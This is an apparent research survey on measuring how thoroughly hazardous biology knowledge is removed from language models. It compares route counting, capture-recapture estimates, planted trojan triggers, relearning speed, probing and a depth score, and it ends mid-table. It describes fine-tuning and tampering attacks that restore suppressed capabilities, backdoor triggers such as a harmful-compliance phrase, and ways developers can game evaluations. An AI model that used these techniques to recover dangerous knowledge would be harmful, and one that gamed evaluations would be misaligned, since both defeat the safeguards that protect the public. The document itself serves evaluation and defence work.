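Making more attempts of one kind can still leave the lower bound far too low. From their 65 unlearned models, Che and colleagues report separate results for the best one from each unlearning method. Representation rerouting had cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 70% to 26%. The best of five attacks that change only the input raised it to 28%, so the unlearning looks nearly complete. The best attack that changes the model's activations or weights raised it to 66%. For ELM (erasure of language memory), accuracy was 24% after unlearning, 38% under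 the best input attack and 71% under the best attack that changes the model. Rerouting therefore looks much safer than ELM when only input attacks are tested, but only slightly safer when attacks that change the model are included.

Che and colleagues then used linear regressions to test whether the results of some attacks could predict how badly a model would do against the worst input attack. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they used only input attacks and 0.83 when they could also choose attacks that change the model. Squaring these figures gives the share of variance explained, which rose from 59% to 69%. The best sets usually combined attacks from several families, as one would expect if attacks from the same family provide mostly the same information. The improvement is modest, though, and predictions could be worse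 for a model made by a new unlearning method.

Fine-tuning can serve as a rough upper bound on what prompts will recover. Che and colleagues fine-tuned each of 65 models on biology texts in two ways and kept the better result, which matched or exceeded the best input attack on 64 of them. For a harder test, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute ran an attack that they kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or exceeded that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

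The bound therefore failed for one model in 13 against an attack that most of the team had never seen. The bound can also be far too cautious, since someone who can only type prompts cannot fine-tune the model. It does not give the number of routes either, because a model with one working prompt and a model with fifty could recover equally well after fine-tuning.

### Estimating the number of unseen routes

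Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many animals in a second catch are marked. The same calculation, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many routes a search has missed.

Suppose two searches find 40 and 30 open routes, with 12 in common. The second search found 12 of the first one's 40 routes, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the routes there are, its 30 routes imply a total of 100. In general,

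N = n₁n₂/m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each search and m is the number found by both. The two searches found 58 different routes between them, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

Chapman's correction for small numbers gives (41 × 31)/13 − 1, or about 97. The usual 95% interval is about 65 to 129, so two searches of this size leave a lot of uncertainty even if every assumption holds.

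With many searches, one can use an estimator that Anne Chao introduced in 1984. It uses f₁, the number of routes that turned up exactly once, and f₂, the number that turned up exactly twice. Routes that every search finds carry little information about the ones that are missing, while routes that searches barely found carry a lot. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, give a short derivation. If all routes are equally easy to find, the number of times each one turns up follows a Poisson distribution with some mean λ. The number of unseen routes, f₀, then satisfies f₁/f₀ ≈ λ, and f₂/f₁ ≈ λ/2. Eliminating λ gives f₀ ≈ f₁²/(2f₂), so the estimated total is

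S = S_obs + f₁²/(2f₂),

where S_obs is the number of different routes found. If no route turned up exactly twice, f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 replaces the last term.

Suppose a series of searches finds 52 routes, of which 22 turned up once and 14 twice. Chao's formula gives a total of 52 + 22²/28, or about 69, which implies that the searches missed 17. But a model with 100 routes would produce roughly the same counts if 50 of them turned up twice on average and the other 50 only 0.2 times. In that case the searches would have missed 48. Nearly all the routes found twice are easy ones, so they make the search look more thorough than it was. The formula is therefore a lower bound when some routes are harder to find than others. Schmitz and Rahmann found that simple estimators of this kind tend to underestimate the total for uneven populations and small samples.

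Software testers already use these methods. *STADS* (2018) treats testing as the discovery of species and uses a version of Chao's formula to set a lower bound on the total number of species. The fraction f₁/n, where n is the number of observations, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new species. If testers record 200 successful recoveries and ten of them used a route that turned up only once, about 5% of further successes should come through routes not yet on the list. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this reasoning to situations that have come up too rarely for a deployed machine-learning system to be reliable in them.

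This fraction is more useful for judging danger than an estimated count, because a route that hardly anyone would find adds little to the fraction. The estimate is an upper bound only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe it as an upper bound on the risk from undiscovered software defects. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the mean estimate was 29.3% and the mean true value was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. The estimate also depends on who does the sampling, because an automated search finds the routes that suit its algorithm and ordinary users may find others.

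### Shared blind spots

Both estimators estimate too few routes if all the searches miss the same ones. Suppose the model in the first example has another 100 open routes in languages that neither search covered. The searches still find 40 and 30 routes with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 100, although the true total is 200. Chao's formula has the same problem, since a route that no search can reach is never found even once.

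A weaker version of the problem arises when both searches favour the same easy routes, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Searches that focus on different kinds of route make the estimate too high. If one mostly tries languages, the other mostly tries chains of facts, and they have only two routes in common, the estimate rises to 600.

Software engineers have applied capture–recapture to code inspection since 1992, treating each inspector's list of defects as one capture. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that the estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute such underestimates to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. For unlearning, these findings are a reason to run at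 least four searches and make them as different as possible.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tests the method on AI agents in a setting where the true number is known. The study used several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions none of them recorded. In the main experiment, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs that remained after excluding 23 with technical problems.

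However, the method could also fail without warning. In one set of simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose an extra fifth of the actions that a separate record, the system's final state, could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. The final-state record was also essential in the main experiment, where the other two logs tended to fail together. With those two alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. Two prompt searches may fail together in the same way, so adding a third would help less than adding a different kind of search.

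The overlap also depends on what counts as two searches finding the same thing. When Theodoro matched log entries by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier, the success rate in one environment fell from 94.6% to 40.1%. Routes have no identifiers. The estimate will be huge if prompts must be identical to match, because almost none will be, and tiny if any two English prompts match. Testing whether the routes are separate before estimating the total avoids both errors.

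These methods have rarely been used in testing language models. Theodoro mentions one earlier project that used capture–recapture to estimate how complete a security audit was, and another that applied it to labeling errors found by language models. In the second, the intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a plain count.

### Models with planted routes

Researchers can test a search, or an estimate based on it, on a model whose routes they planted themselves. For example, they could use a password-locked model, which is trained to show a capability only when the prompt contains a password. They could train it so that any one of 20 passwords unlocks the same capability, then count how many the search finds.

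Planted routes can also serve as the marked animals in a capture-recapture estimate. If a search finds 30 open routes, including 5 of the 20 planted ones, it has found a quarter of the planted routes. If it is equally good at finding the others, the model has 30 × 20/5 = 120 routes in total.

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge was a large test of this kind. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe models that the organisers had trained to produce 100 target texts, each in response to any of ten planted triggers. Contestants received all 100 targets, but the triggers for only 20, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The judges scored how reliably the submitted triggers produced the targets and how closely those triggers resembled the planted ones.

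The winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the targets and 0.167 for resemblance to the planted triggers. The second score measures overlapping words, not the share of triggers found. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.14 for randomly sampled sentences. The teams could therefore produce almost any target but recovered almost none of the planted triggers. Small changes to a planted trigger often made it work better, which suggests that the models had a great many working triggers that nobody had planted.

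An attack success rate of nearly 100% therefore gave almost no information about the planted routes. The marked-animal calculation gives no useful total here either, because the number of planted routes recovered is close to zero.

It's also unclear how many of the unplanned triggers count as routes. The contestants knew the exact target texts, so their optimised inputs may just have forced the model to produce them. Running the same search on a model without planted triggers would show how much of the success came from forcing. The 1,000 planted triggers may not have been separate either. One team found that starting from a trigger for one target greatly sped up the search for a trigger for another, even when the two had nothing in common, so the triggers may share part of a mechanism.

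Participants in another contest were more successful at recovering planted triggers. The organisers trained models to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret phrase. According to *Competition Report* (2024), one team recovered the phrase "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, and two other teams found strings that worked better than the planted one. On a different model, the planted phrase outperformed every submission. Unplanned routes can therefore be stronger than planted ones, but not in every model.

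Searching is harder without known targets. In the US research programme TrojAI, teams built detectors that only had to identify which models contained a planted trigger. On language models in October 2024, the detectors scored below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

Planted problems can also reveal when a searcher stops searching too early. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) asked language models to find security flaws in files with a known number of them. In C code, Qwen2.5-32B found 70% of the flaws in files with one flaw and 15% in files with nine, an average of 0.7 and 1.3 flaws per file. The number found less than doubled while the true number rose ninefold. If language models that search for open routes behave the same way, their counts will differ little between badly unlearned and well-unlearned models.

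A search that recovers planted routes may still miss those that unlearning leaves behind. A planted trigger is a specific string that the developers trained into the model, while unlearning may leave the capability partly accessible to prompts in a whole language. The test is more informative if the planted routes include several kinds, such as passwords, languages and chains of facts.

### Keeping some routes secret

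If developers know which routes an evaluator will test, they can train the model to block only those. *Leak@k* introduces RULE, a method that shows how effective training against a particular measure can be. Each round of RULE samples many answers to the forget-set questions, adds the leaking answers to the forget set, and runs unlearning again.

On *TOFU*, this reduced leakage to 0.1% of questions with one answer per question and 4.1% with 128. The retain-only model leaked on 62.2% with 128 answers, so RULE's residual access is −2.2. RULE's model also scored best on retained knowledge of all the methods compared, so it isn't simply broken and has probably learned to avoid the right answers. The training used the same questions as the test, so the result is no evidence that the model would also withhold the facts in another language or when asked for related facts.

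Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some routes secret. Suppose a developer has a list of 40 languages and cuts the number that are open from 30 to 2. If the evaluator then tests 20 unlisted languages and finds 12 open, the developer has mostly blocked the listed languages instead of removing the knowledge. If only one of the 20 is open, the removal has spread beyond the list.

The evaluator should hide whole families of routes, not just extra examples from a known family. New paraphrases in a listed language may be so close to the listed ones that the training closes them too. In the contest described in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), participants developed their methods on a model with five known triggers and were tested on models with tens of secret ones. That checks whether a method works on new triggers, but not whether it works on other kinds of route. The UK AI Security Institute's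 private attack was a stricter test in this respect. A hidden family stops being useful once developers learn what it is, so evaluators need new ones from time to time.

Developers can also lower the count without closing any routes, by reducing each route's success rate to just below the threshold. If an evaluator counts a route as open when it succeeds at least 10% of the time, a model with 50 routes at 9% has a count of zero. An attacker who tried all 50 would still succeed 99% of the time if the outcomes were independent. Evaluators can reveal this by reporting the overall success rate beside the count.

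Training against a list of known routes also distorts estimates of the total. If the developer closes every route that the first search found, repeating that search on the new model finds nothing, so there is no overlap between the searches to base an estimate on. The estimate therefore requires running both searches on the final model, without the developer having trained against either of them.

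## Comparison with relearning speed

An experimenter can train the unlearned model a little further and record how soon the capability returns, instead of searching for prompts that elicit it. A model that still stores the knowledge should need fewer training steps or examples than one learning it from scratch.

To measure relearning speed, the experimenter fine-tunes the unlearned model and a retain-only model on the same data with the same settings, and counts the steps each needs to reach a chosen accuracy. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 60% after 30 steps. If the retain-only model needs 3,000, most of what came back was already in the unlearned model's weights. If it needs 35, the training taught both models the material, so the 30 steps aren't evidence of leftover knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) consider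 the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with relearning time, because a step count alone can't show whether knowledge was hidden or removed.

### Training data, learning rate and stopping level

Training on the forgotten material is the strongest attack, but it also reteaches that material. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model can look robust when the attacker trains only on retained data, yet recover most of the forgotten content when the attacker adds the forget set. Training on other text, whether related or unrelated, avoids most of the reteaching, as when school mathematics restored biology knowledge in the six unlearned Llama models. But text on another subject can still resemble the forget set in form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that similar sentence structure drives recovery from harmless text more than a shared topic does. Recovery was also faster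 when the attacker used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, instead of training the whole model.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can affect relearning speed more than the unlearning method does. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B until they scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio. The table shows the average number of steps this took at three learning rates.

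| Model | Score before fine-tuning (%) | Steps at 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 10⁻⁵ | Steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2 | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| Representation rerouting | 25.1 | 300 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9 | not reached in 510 | 30 | 23 |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | not reached in 510 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0 | not reached in 510 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest rate, 510 steps raise TAR's score only from 29.0% to 30.7%, which makes the knowledge appear to be gone. At ten times that rate, the same model passes 60% in 66 steps. GradDiff and TAR also swap places between the last two columns. An experimenter should therefore try several rates and report the fastest recovery for each model, including the retain-only one. The same difficulty arises with image classifiers. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) turns the delay in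 relearning into a score, and the step size must balance the score's sensitivity against the computation it requires.

The 60% stopping level also affects the comparison, because the original model scores only 48.2% in this test and must itself learn something new to reach 60%. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the original model takes 20 steps and the ELM model takes 23, although ELM starts 28 points lower. Much of ELM's training may therefore be ordinary learning rather than recovery. A target between the retain-only score and the original score would measure recovery more directly.

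### Few open prompts, fast recovery

In the tests by Che and colleagues, rerouting resisted input attacks but not tampering, which changes a model's activations or weights. The table adds RMU, GradDiff and TAR to rerouting and ELM, again using the best model from each method. For residual access, the floor is 25% accuracy and the ceiling is the original model's accuracy under the same kind of attack. Fluency is the model's score for long written answers, from 0 to 1.

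| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Residual access, input | Residual access, tampering | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
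| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

At a threshold of 0.10, none of the five input attacks opens a route in the rerouted model, so the capability would appear to be removed if only input routes were counted. Tampering, however, closes 89% of the gap. The two measures also rank methods differently, because rerouting resists prompts better than RMU does but resists tampering less well.

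The GradDiff and TAR results are harder to interpret because both models write so poorly. GradDiff's MMLU accuracy had fallen only from 0.64 to 0.52, while tampering raised its biology score by 0.42, so repair of its general ability probably explains only a small part of its recovery. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's score by more than 10 points, but this may not mean TAR is robust, because a model this damaged may be failing for reasons unrelated to biology. The TAR model in the previous table also recovered within 66 steps at a suitable learning rate.

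A single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods that Che and colleagues tested. The step used 64 extracts from non-hazardous biology papers, each up to 512 tokens long, for a total of at most about 33,000 tokens. The study has no retain-only control, but a model could hardly learn the answers to a quarter of the hazardous questions from so little harmless text. Most of those answers must have been in the weights already. The result also suggests that much of the block was shared across questions, because one small update, computed from text about other facts, restored so many answers at once.

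### Testing on facts left out of the training

Deeb and Roger had earlier built a general test on this principle. They take a set of independent facts, such as the years in which various events happened, and divide it into two parts, T and V. They unlearn both parts, fine-tune the model on T, and test it on V. Knowing when one event happened does not help anyone guess the date of another, so correct answers about V have to come from the weights. T usually contained 628 questions and V 157. Their measure is

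recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training).

For knowledge from a model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested (gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers), counting only unlearned models that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on retained material. The formula does not correct for guessing, but the correction changes little. If the original model scores 65%, a rate of 88% means a score of 57.2%, or a residual access of (57.2 − 25)/(65 − 25) = 0.81.

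Deeb and Roger also ran the control that Che and colleagues lacked. They invented names with random birth years, took a model that had never seen them, and trained it on T. It scored at most 31.2% on V, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they first taught a model all the birth years and then unlearned them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, little more than the minimum of 25% that guessing alone would give. Facts that a model learned just before unlearning may therefore be easier to remove. If so, benchmarks such as *TOFU*, which teach the facts first, would make unlearning look deeper than it is on older knowledge.

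To check that the test detects hidden knowledge, they made a model certain to contain some. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress the birthdays. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and training on T restored it to 83%.

The test can miss stored knowledge if each fact is suppressed separately, because training on T would then restore only the facts in T. Recovery on V shows that the facts in V are still stored and that the same mechanism suppresses both sets. If V does not recover, its facts could be gone or suppressed separately. Prompts in other wordings or languages might distinguish these cases, since they could elicit one fact without restoring the others.

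### Claims of resistance

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, use the split between T and V to support one of the strongest recent claims. They apply principal component analysis to a model's activations on the forget set and find that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the directions with the greatest variance. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of a change that T_r steps of relearning reverse along direction k:

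recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T_r),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If cσₖ² is 0.1, 30 steps reverse 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, they reverse only 3%. Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU (minor component unlearning), therefore removes the dominant directions from the training objective, which pushes the changes into the minor ones.

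On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6% before unlearning. After unlearning and relearning, the RMU model scored 54.6%, while the best combination that included MCU scored 31.6%. With 25% as the floor, residual access is 0.91 for RMU and 0.20 for the combination. The combination's result may be close to complete removal, since a model with no knowledge of the birthdays reached 31.2% in Deeb and Roger's control. But MCU accounts for only part of the reduction. The base method in that combination ended at 55.8% alone, 52.0% with MCU, 37.2% with an older technique called CIR, and 31.6% with both.

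*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* reports that CIR lowers post-attack accuracy on hazardous biology by 30 times as much as circuit breakers do. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying figures, because circuit breakers leave almost no reduction after fine-tuning. For example, if circuit breakers lowered accuracy by half a point, CIR would lower it by 15 points. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that adding its method to RMU lowers recovery on WMDP and *MUSE* under both harmful and harmless fine-tuning. A search over more learning rates and kinds of training data could still find a faster recovery for any of these methods.

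A model can also resist relearning because it is broken. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if brief further training restores performance to about its original level. They put Yi-6B through 100 successive rounds of unlearning by gradient ascent. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and relearning raised it to 80.0%. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy on the forget set fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1%, but accuracy on the retain set also fell from 65.5% to zero and recovered only to 1.8%.

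Xu and colleagues use "irreversible forgetting" only for damage confined to the forget set. None of the 24 combinations of method and setting in this experiment produced it. Several relearned models scored higher on the forget set than the original model did, and one reached 83.8%, so relearning probably added new knowledge as well as restoring the old.

### Models that never learned the material

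O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models of the same size that had learned the hazardous biology and then undergone circuit breaking, their name for representation rerouting. The two kinds of model differed only slightly in how well they resisted prompts. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt contained 16 worked examples, and filtering held up better against optimised prompts.

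Fine-tuning affected the filtered and circuit-broken models very differently. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much training as the other safeguards withstood. Even training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, quickly undid the circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. A count based on those prompts would have given both kinds of model about the same depth rating, even though the circuit-broken models still stored material that the filtered models had never learned.

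The circuit-broken models also mostly failed to use a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues put one in the prompt. The filtered models used it, as a retain-only model can. The filtered models' success does not count as an open route, because the prompt contains the answer. This ability is still dangerous in practice, since someone could connect such a model to a search engine.

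Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, more directly separated a model's behaviour from its stored knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. Its residual access on ordinary text was therefore close to zero. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried. They tested for remaining Korean ability only by fine-tuning, so unusual prompts might also have revealed it.

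A third network, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training a new network on another model's outputs is called distillation, and it appears to pass on the behaviour without the hidden knowledge. Distilling models after ordinary unlearning also made them much slower to relearn.

Distilling into a new network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues developed a version called UNDO that needs less. It damages the unlearned model's weights θ by replacing them with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is random noise and β scales it, and then repairs the model by distillation. Raising α makes the model more resistant to relearning but increases the computation needed to repair it. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. Results on the larger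 Gemma 2 2B were less clear. Relearning of WMDP material slowed, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training corpus.

### Slow relearning without removal

Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. SpecDef, a method developed by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, makes a model hard to train without removing anything. It greatly increases the largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs) of some weight matrices and inserts layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs stay the same but training becomes unstable. Without SpecDef, the ELM model took between 20 and 120 steps to reach 60%, depending on the learning rate. With a strong enough version of SpecDef, it broke down within about ten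 steps at every rate, without recovering the biology capability. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an informed attacker can undo this kind of protection by enlarging the model.

SpecDef shows that two models can give identical outputs to every input and still relearn at very different speeds, because training depends on how the weights produce those outputs. Such models have the same open input routes, so counting those routes would not distinguish them.

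Relearning speed can also mislead in the other direction. Deeb and Roger define complete removal as a state in which the weights would be statistically the same whatever the right answer had been. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that even this condition does not guarantee slow relearning. It also reports that changing the weights without changing a model's outputs can erase or reverse the advantage of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model. Those runs show that a gap in relearning speed does not directly measure how much information is missing, though they lasted only 293 steps and do not show what would happen over 10,000.

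A toy model from the same paper shows how hidden and absent knowledge can look alike. The model is a single number θ, which starts at 0, and the answer to be learned is +1 or −1. Each training step moves θ halfway towards its target. After one step towards the answer and then 19 towards 0, θ is about one millionth of the answer, but the answer can still be read perfectly from its sign. Suppose each relearning step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and relearning stops once θ is within 0.2 of the answer. This takes 16 steps, the same number as for a model that was never trained on the answer. A model whose last training step was towards the answer starts relearning at half the answer's value and needs only nine steps. Relearning speed therefore identifies only one of the two models that store the answer.

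### When the two measures should agree

If the knowledge is gone, the count should be zero and relearning should usually be as slow as for the retain-only model. If the suppression is weak, as with ELM, both prompts and fine-tuning should recover the knowledge. The two measures give different results when a single blocking mechanism stops every prompt tested but can be undone by a small change in the weights, or when someone has made the weights hard to train.

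Which measure matters more depends on what an attacker can do. Anyone who downloads an openly released model can fine-tune it, so having few input routes to the capability offers little protection if relearning takes 30 steps. For a closed model, the count is the more direct measure, but fast relearning is still a warning sign for the developer because any prompt that gets past the block can reach the remaining knowledge.

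Letting customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers is an intermediate case. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces K-FADE, an unlearning method that does not withstand full fine-tuning. But the developer can reapply the same weight change afterwards, which restores much of the unlearning. Relearning speed therefore overstates the danger as long as the developer controls the final weights.

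Che et al. and O'Brien et al. each tested prompts and fine-tuning on the same models, but neither counted separate routes. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) comes close for image classifiers. It adds slight random noise to forgotten images and compares how often the unlearned model and a retrained one still recognise them. A ratio of the first rate to the second above 1 indicates residual knowledge, and the paper presents this ratio as a necessary complement to relearning time. However, the ratio measures how much of the neighbourhood around a known input the model still recognises, and doesn't count separate routes.

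Che and colleagues have released 64 of their unlearned models, so a direct comparison is possible. Researchers could count the separate input routes to the suppressed capability in each model and measure how fast the model relearns it, then test whether a kind of prompt used in neither measurement recovers the capability. If the count predicted recovery among models that relearn equally fast, it would add information beyond relearning speed.

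## Comparison with probing accuracy and internal depth scores

Probing looks for hidden knowledge in the activations of the unchanged model, whereas fine-tuning finds it by changing the model's weights. The experimenter runs the model on many questions, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier to pick the right answer from those activations alone. Probing accuracy is the share of new questions that the classifier gets right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, calls probing a standard tool for finding safety-relevant concepts such as refusal and planted backdoors.

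### Trained probes

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Lynch, Guo and colleagues trained probes at every layer of a version of Llama 2 that was supposed to have forgotten the Harry Potter novels. In many cases where the model answered wrongly, a probe could still read the right answer from its activations.

However, a probe may read information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense was no help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.2% accuracy, almost the same as the 82.4% for a model trained on mixed tenses (guessing would give 50%). Much of this information came from the word vectors the models started with. In a related comparison, starting from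 random word vectors cut the accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%.

A probe on an unlearned model may likewise pick up clues in the question, or knowledge that a retain-only model also has. Evaluators can correct for this by probing the retain-only model too and converting the accuracies to residual access. If probes score 90% on the original model, 70% on the unlearned one and 60% on the retain-only one, residual access is (70 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.33, much less than one might infer from the 70% alone.

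Probing measures whether information is available, not whether it affects the output, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026). Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), whose paper shares the title *Do LLMs Really Forget?* with the one by Wei and colleagues, prove that information can be fully available to a probe yet have no effect on the output. A model's output head turns its final activations into a score for each possible next token. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) give the same probabilities. If moving the activations along some direction raises every score equally, information stored along that direction never reaches the output. A probe could read a fact stored this way perfectly although no prompt could bring it out, so the count of open input routes would be zero.

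Low probing accuracy is not conclusive evidence that knowledge is gone, because the probe may be too simple to detect it. RMU appears to remove knowledge when tested with linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained a copy of the output head at each layer to write out the answers, using 80% of the forget-set questions for training and the rest for testing. These probes recovered substantial hazardous knowledge from an RMU model, more than its multiple-choice score suggested. In another test, an NPO model gave the wrong year for a party mentioned in a news article, while a probe a few layers before the output gave the right one. The study compared its results with the original model and the unlearned models' own answers. Probing a model trained only on the retain set would show how many of the recovered answers were good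 guesses.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses an internal readout to score whether a model recognises an answer. A circuit-broken model scored 0.90, compared with about 0.30 for items it didn't know. The high score is consistent with how fast such models relearn, but not with their having almost no open input routes. After RMU, recognition fell from 0.85 to 0.39 in Gemma 2 9B, close to the 0.35 for unknown items, and the paper treats this as erasure. In Zephyr 7B it fell from 0.91 to 0.46. But removing RMU's junk directions from a version of Zephyr recovered most of its lost biology accuracy, so the readout probably missed knowledge that the junk obscured.

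### Tests of stored vectors

Some tests examine the weights instead of the activations. Each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part that outputs a sum of stored vectors, with the input determining how much each vector contributes. Passing one of these vectors through the output head gives a score for every token. For a few vectors, the top tokens clearly belong to one subject, such as "Harry", "Hog" and "wand". Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) call these concept vectors in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They collected 285 from Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, keeping only those where adding noise disrupted answers about the vector's concept but not about others.

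They then applied unlearning methods and compared each vector's top 200 tokens before and after. The Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists that share 198 tokens have a similarity of 198/202 = 0.98. In Llama 2, the similarity was at least 0.98 for every method based on gradient ascent or on preferences, including NPO. These methods hardly changed the stored vectors, although the models had largely stopped giving their old answers.

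Directly damaging a concept vector reduced the similarity to 0.06, but the model's answers about the concept still overlapped considerably with the old ones (0.53, where 1 means no change). Gradient difference left the vector intact but reduced the overlap to 0.13. An intact vector is therefore evidence that a stored trace remains. Other parameters also hold the knowledge, so destroying the vector doesn't show that the routes to that knowledge are closed.

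Concept vectors can also help show whether different attacks share a route. In a Llama 2 model unlearned with gradient difference, five of six jailbreaks raised the average activation of the relevant vectors from 2.14 to as much as 3.51, so those five may draw on the same stored knowledge. The sixth, which used a language with little training data, lowered the average activation to 1.26 and may work differently. But the same jailbreaks had similar effects on the original model, where the activation rose from 2.50 to as much as 4.02, so the increase isn't specific to undoing the unlearning. The test also covered only ten concepts.

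A large internal change is not evidence of removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured structural change related to the forgotten subject in 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Models that changed more tended to regain more accuracy when retrained (a rank correlation of 0.65). This is partly because some unlearning attempts changed almost nothing, so there was little lost accuracy to regain. But the RMU model changed a lot and still regained 27 percentage points.

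### The Unlearning Depth Score

The score that Lee, Kim and Jo introduced in May 2026 uses the original model's later layers, rather than a trained probe, to test whether the unlearned model's activations still carry the fact. It requires the original model, the retain-only model and the unlearned model.

The experimenter gives all three the same question and correct answer, and looks only at the tokens that carry the fact, such as a name or a genre. The calculation then has four steps:

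1. At one layer of the original model, replace the activations from which it predicts those tokens with the retain-only model's activations. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record how far the average log-probability of the tokens falls. Call this drop a. Repeat for every layer.
2. Keep the layers where a is more than 0.05. At these layers, the original model carries knowledge that the retain-only model lacks.
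3. Repeat the replacement with the unlearned model's activations, and call the drop b.
4. Divide b by a at each layer, limit the ratio to between 0 and 1, and average the ratios with the a's as weights.

In symbols, the score for one fact is

UDS = Σ aₗ · clip(bₗ/aₗ, 0, 1) / Σ aₗ,

where l runs over the layers kept. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations are as unhelpful as the retain-only model's, and 0 means that the knowledge is intact. So 1 − UDS resembles residual access, measured inside the model.

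The logit lens is an alternative that passes the activations at each layer straight through the original model's output head. The resulting log-probability gaps for the retain-only and unlearned models can replace a and b in the formula. The table compares the two methods on one fact, that a fictitious author writes "historical fiction". The unlearned model was trained to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer. The paper lists every other layer.

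| Layer | Patching: a | Patching: b | Ratio | Output head: a | Output head: b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
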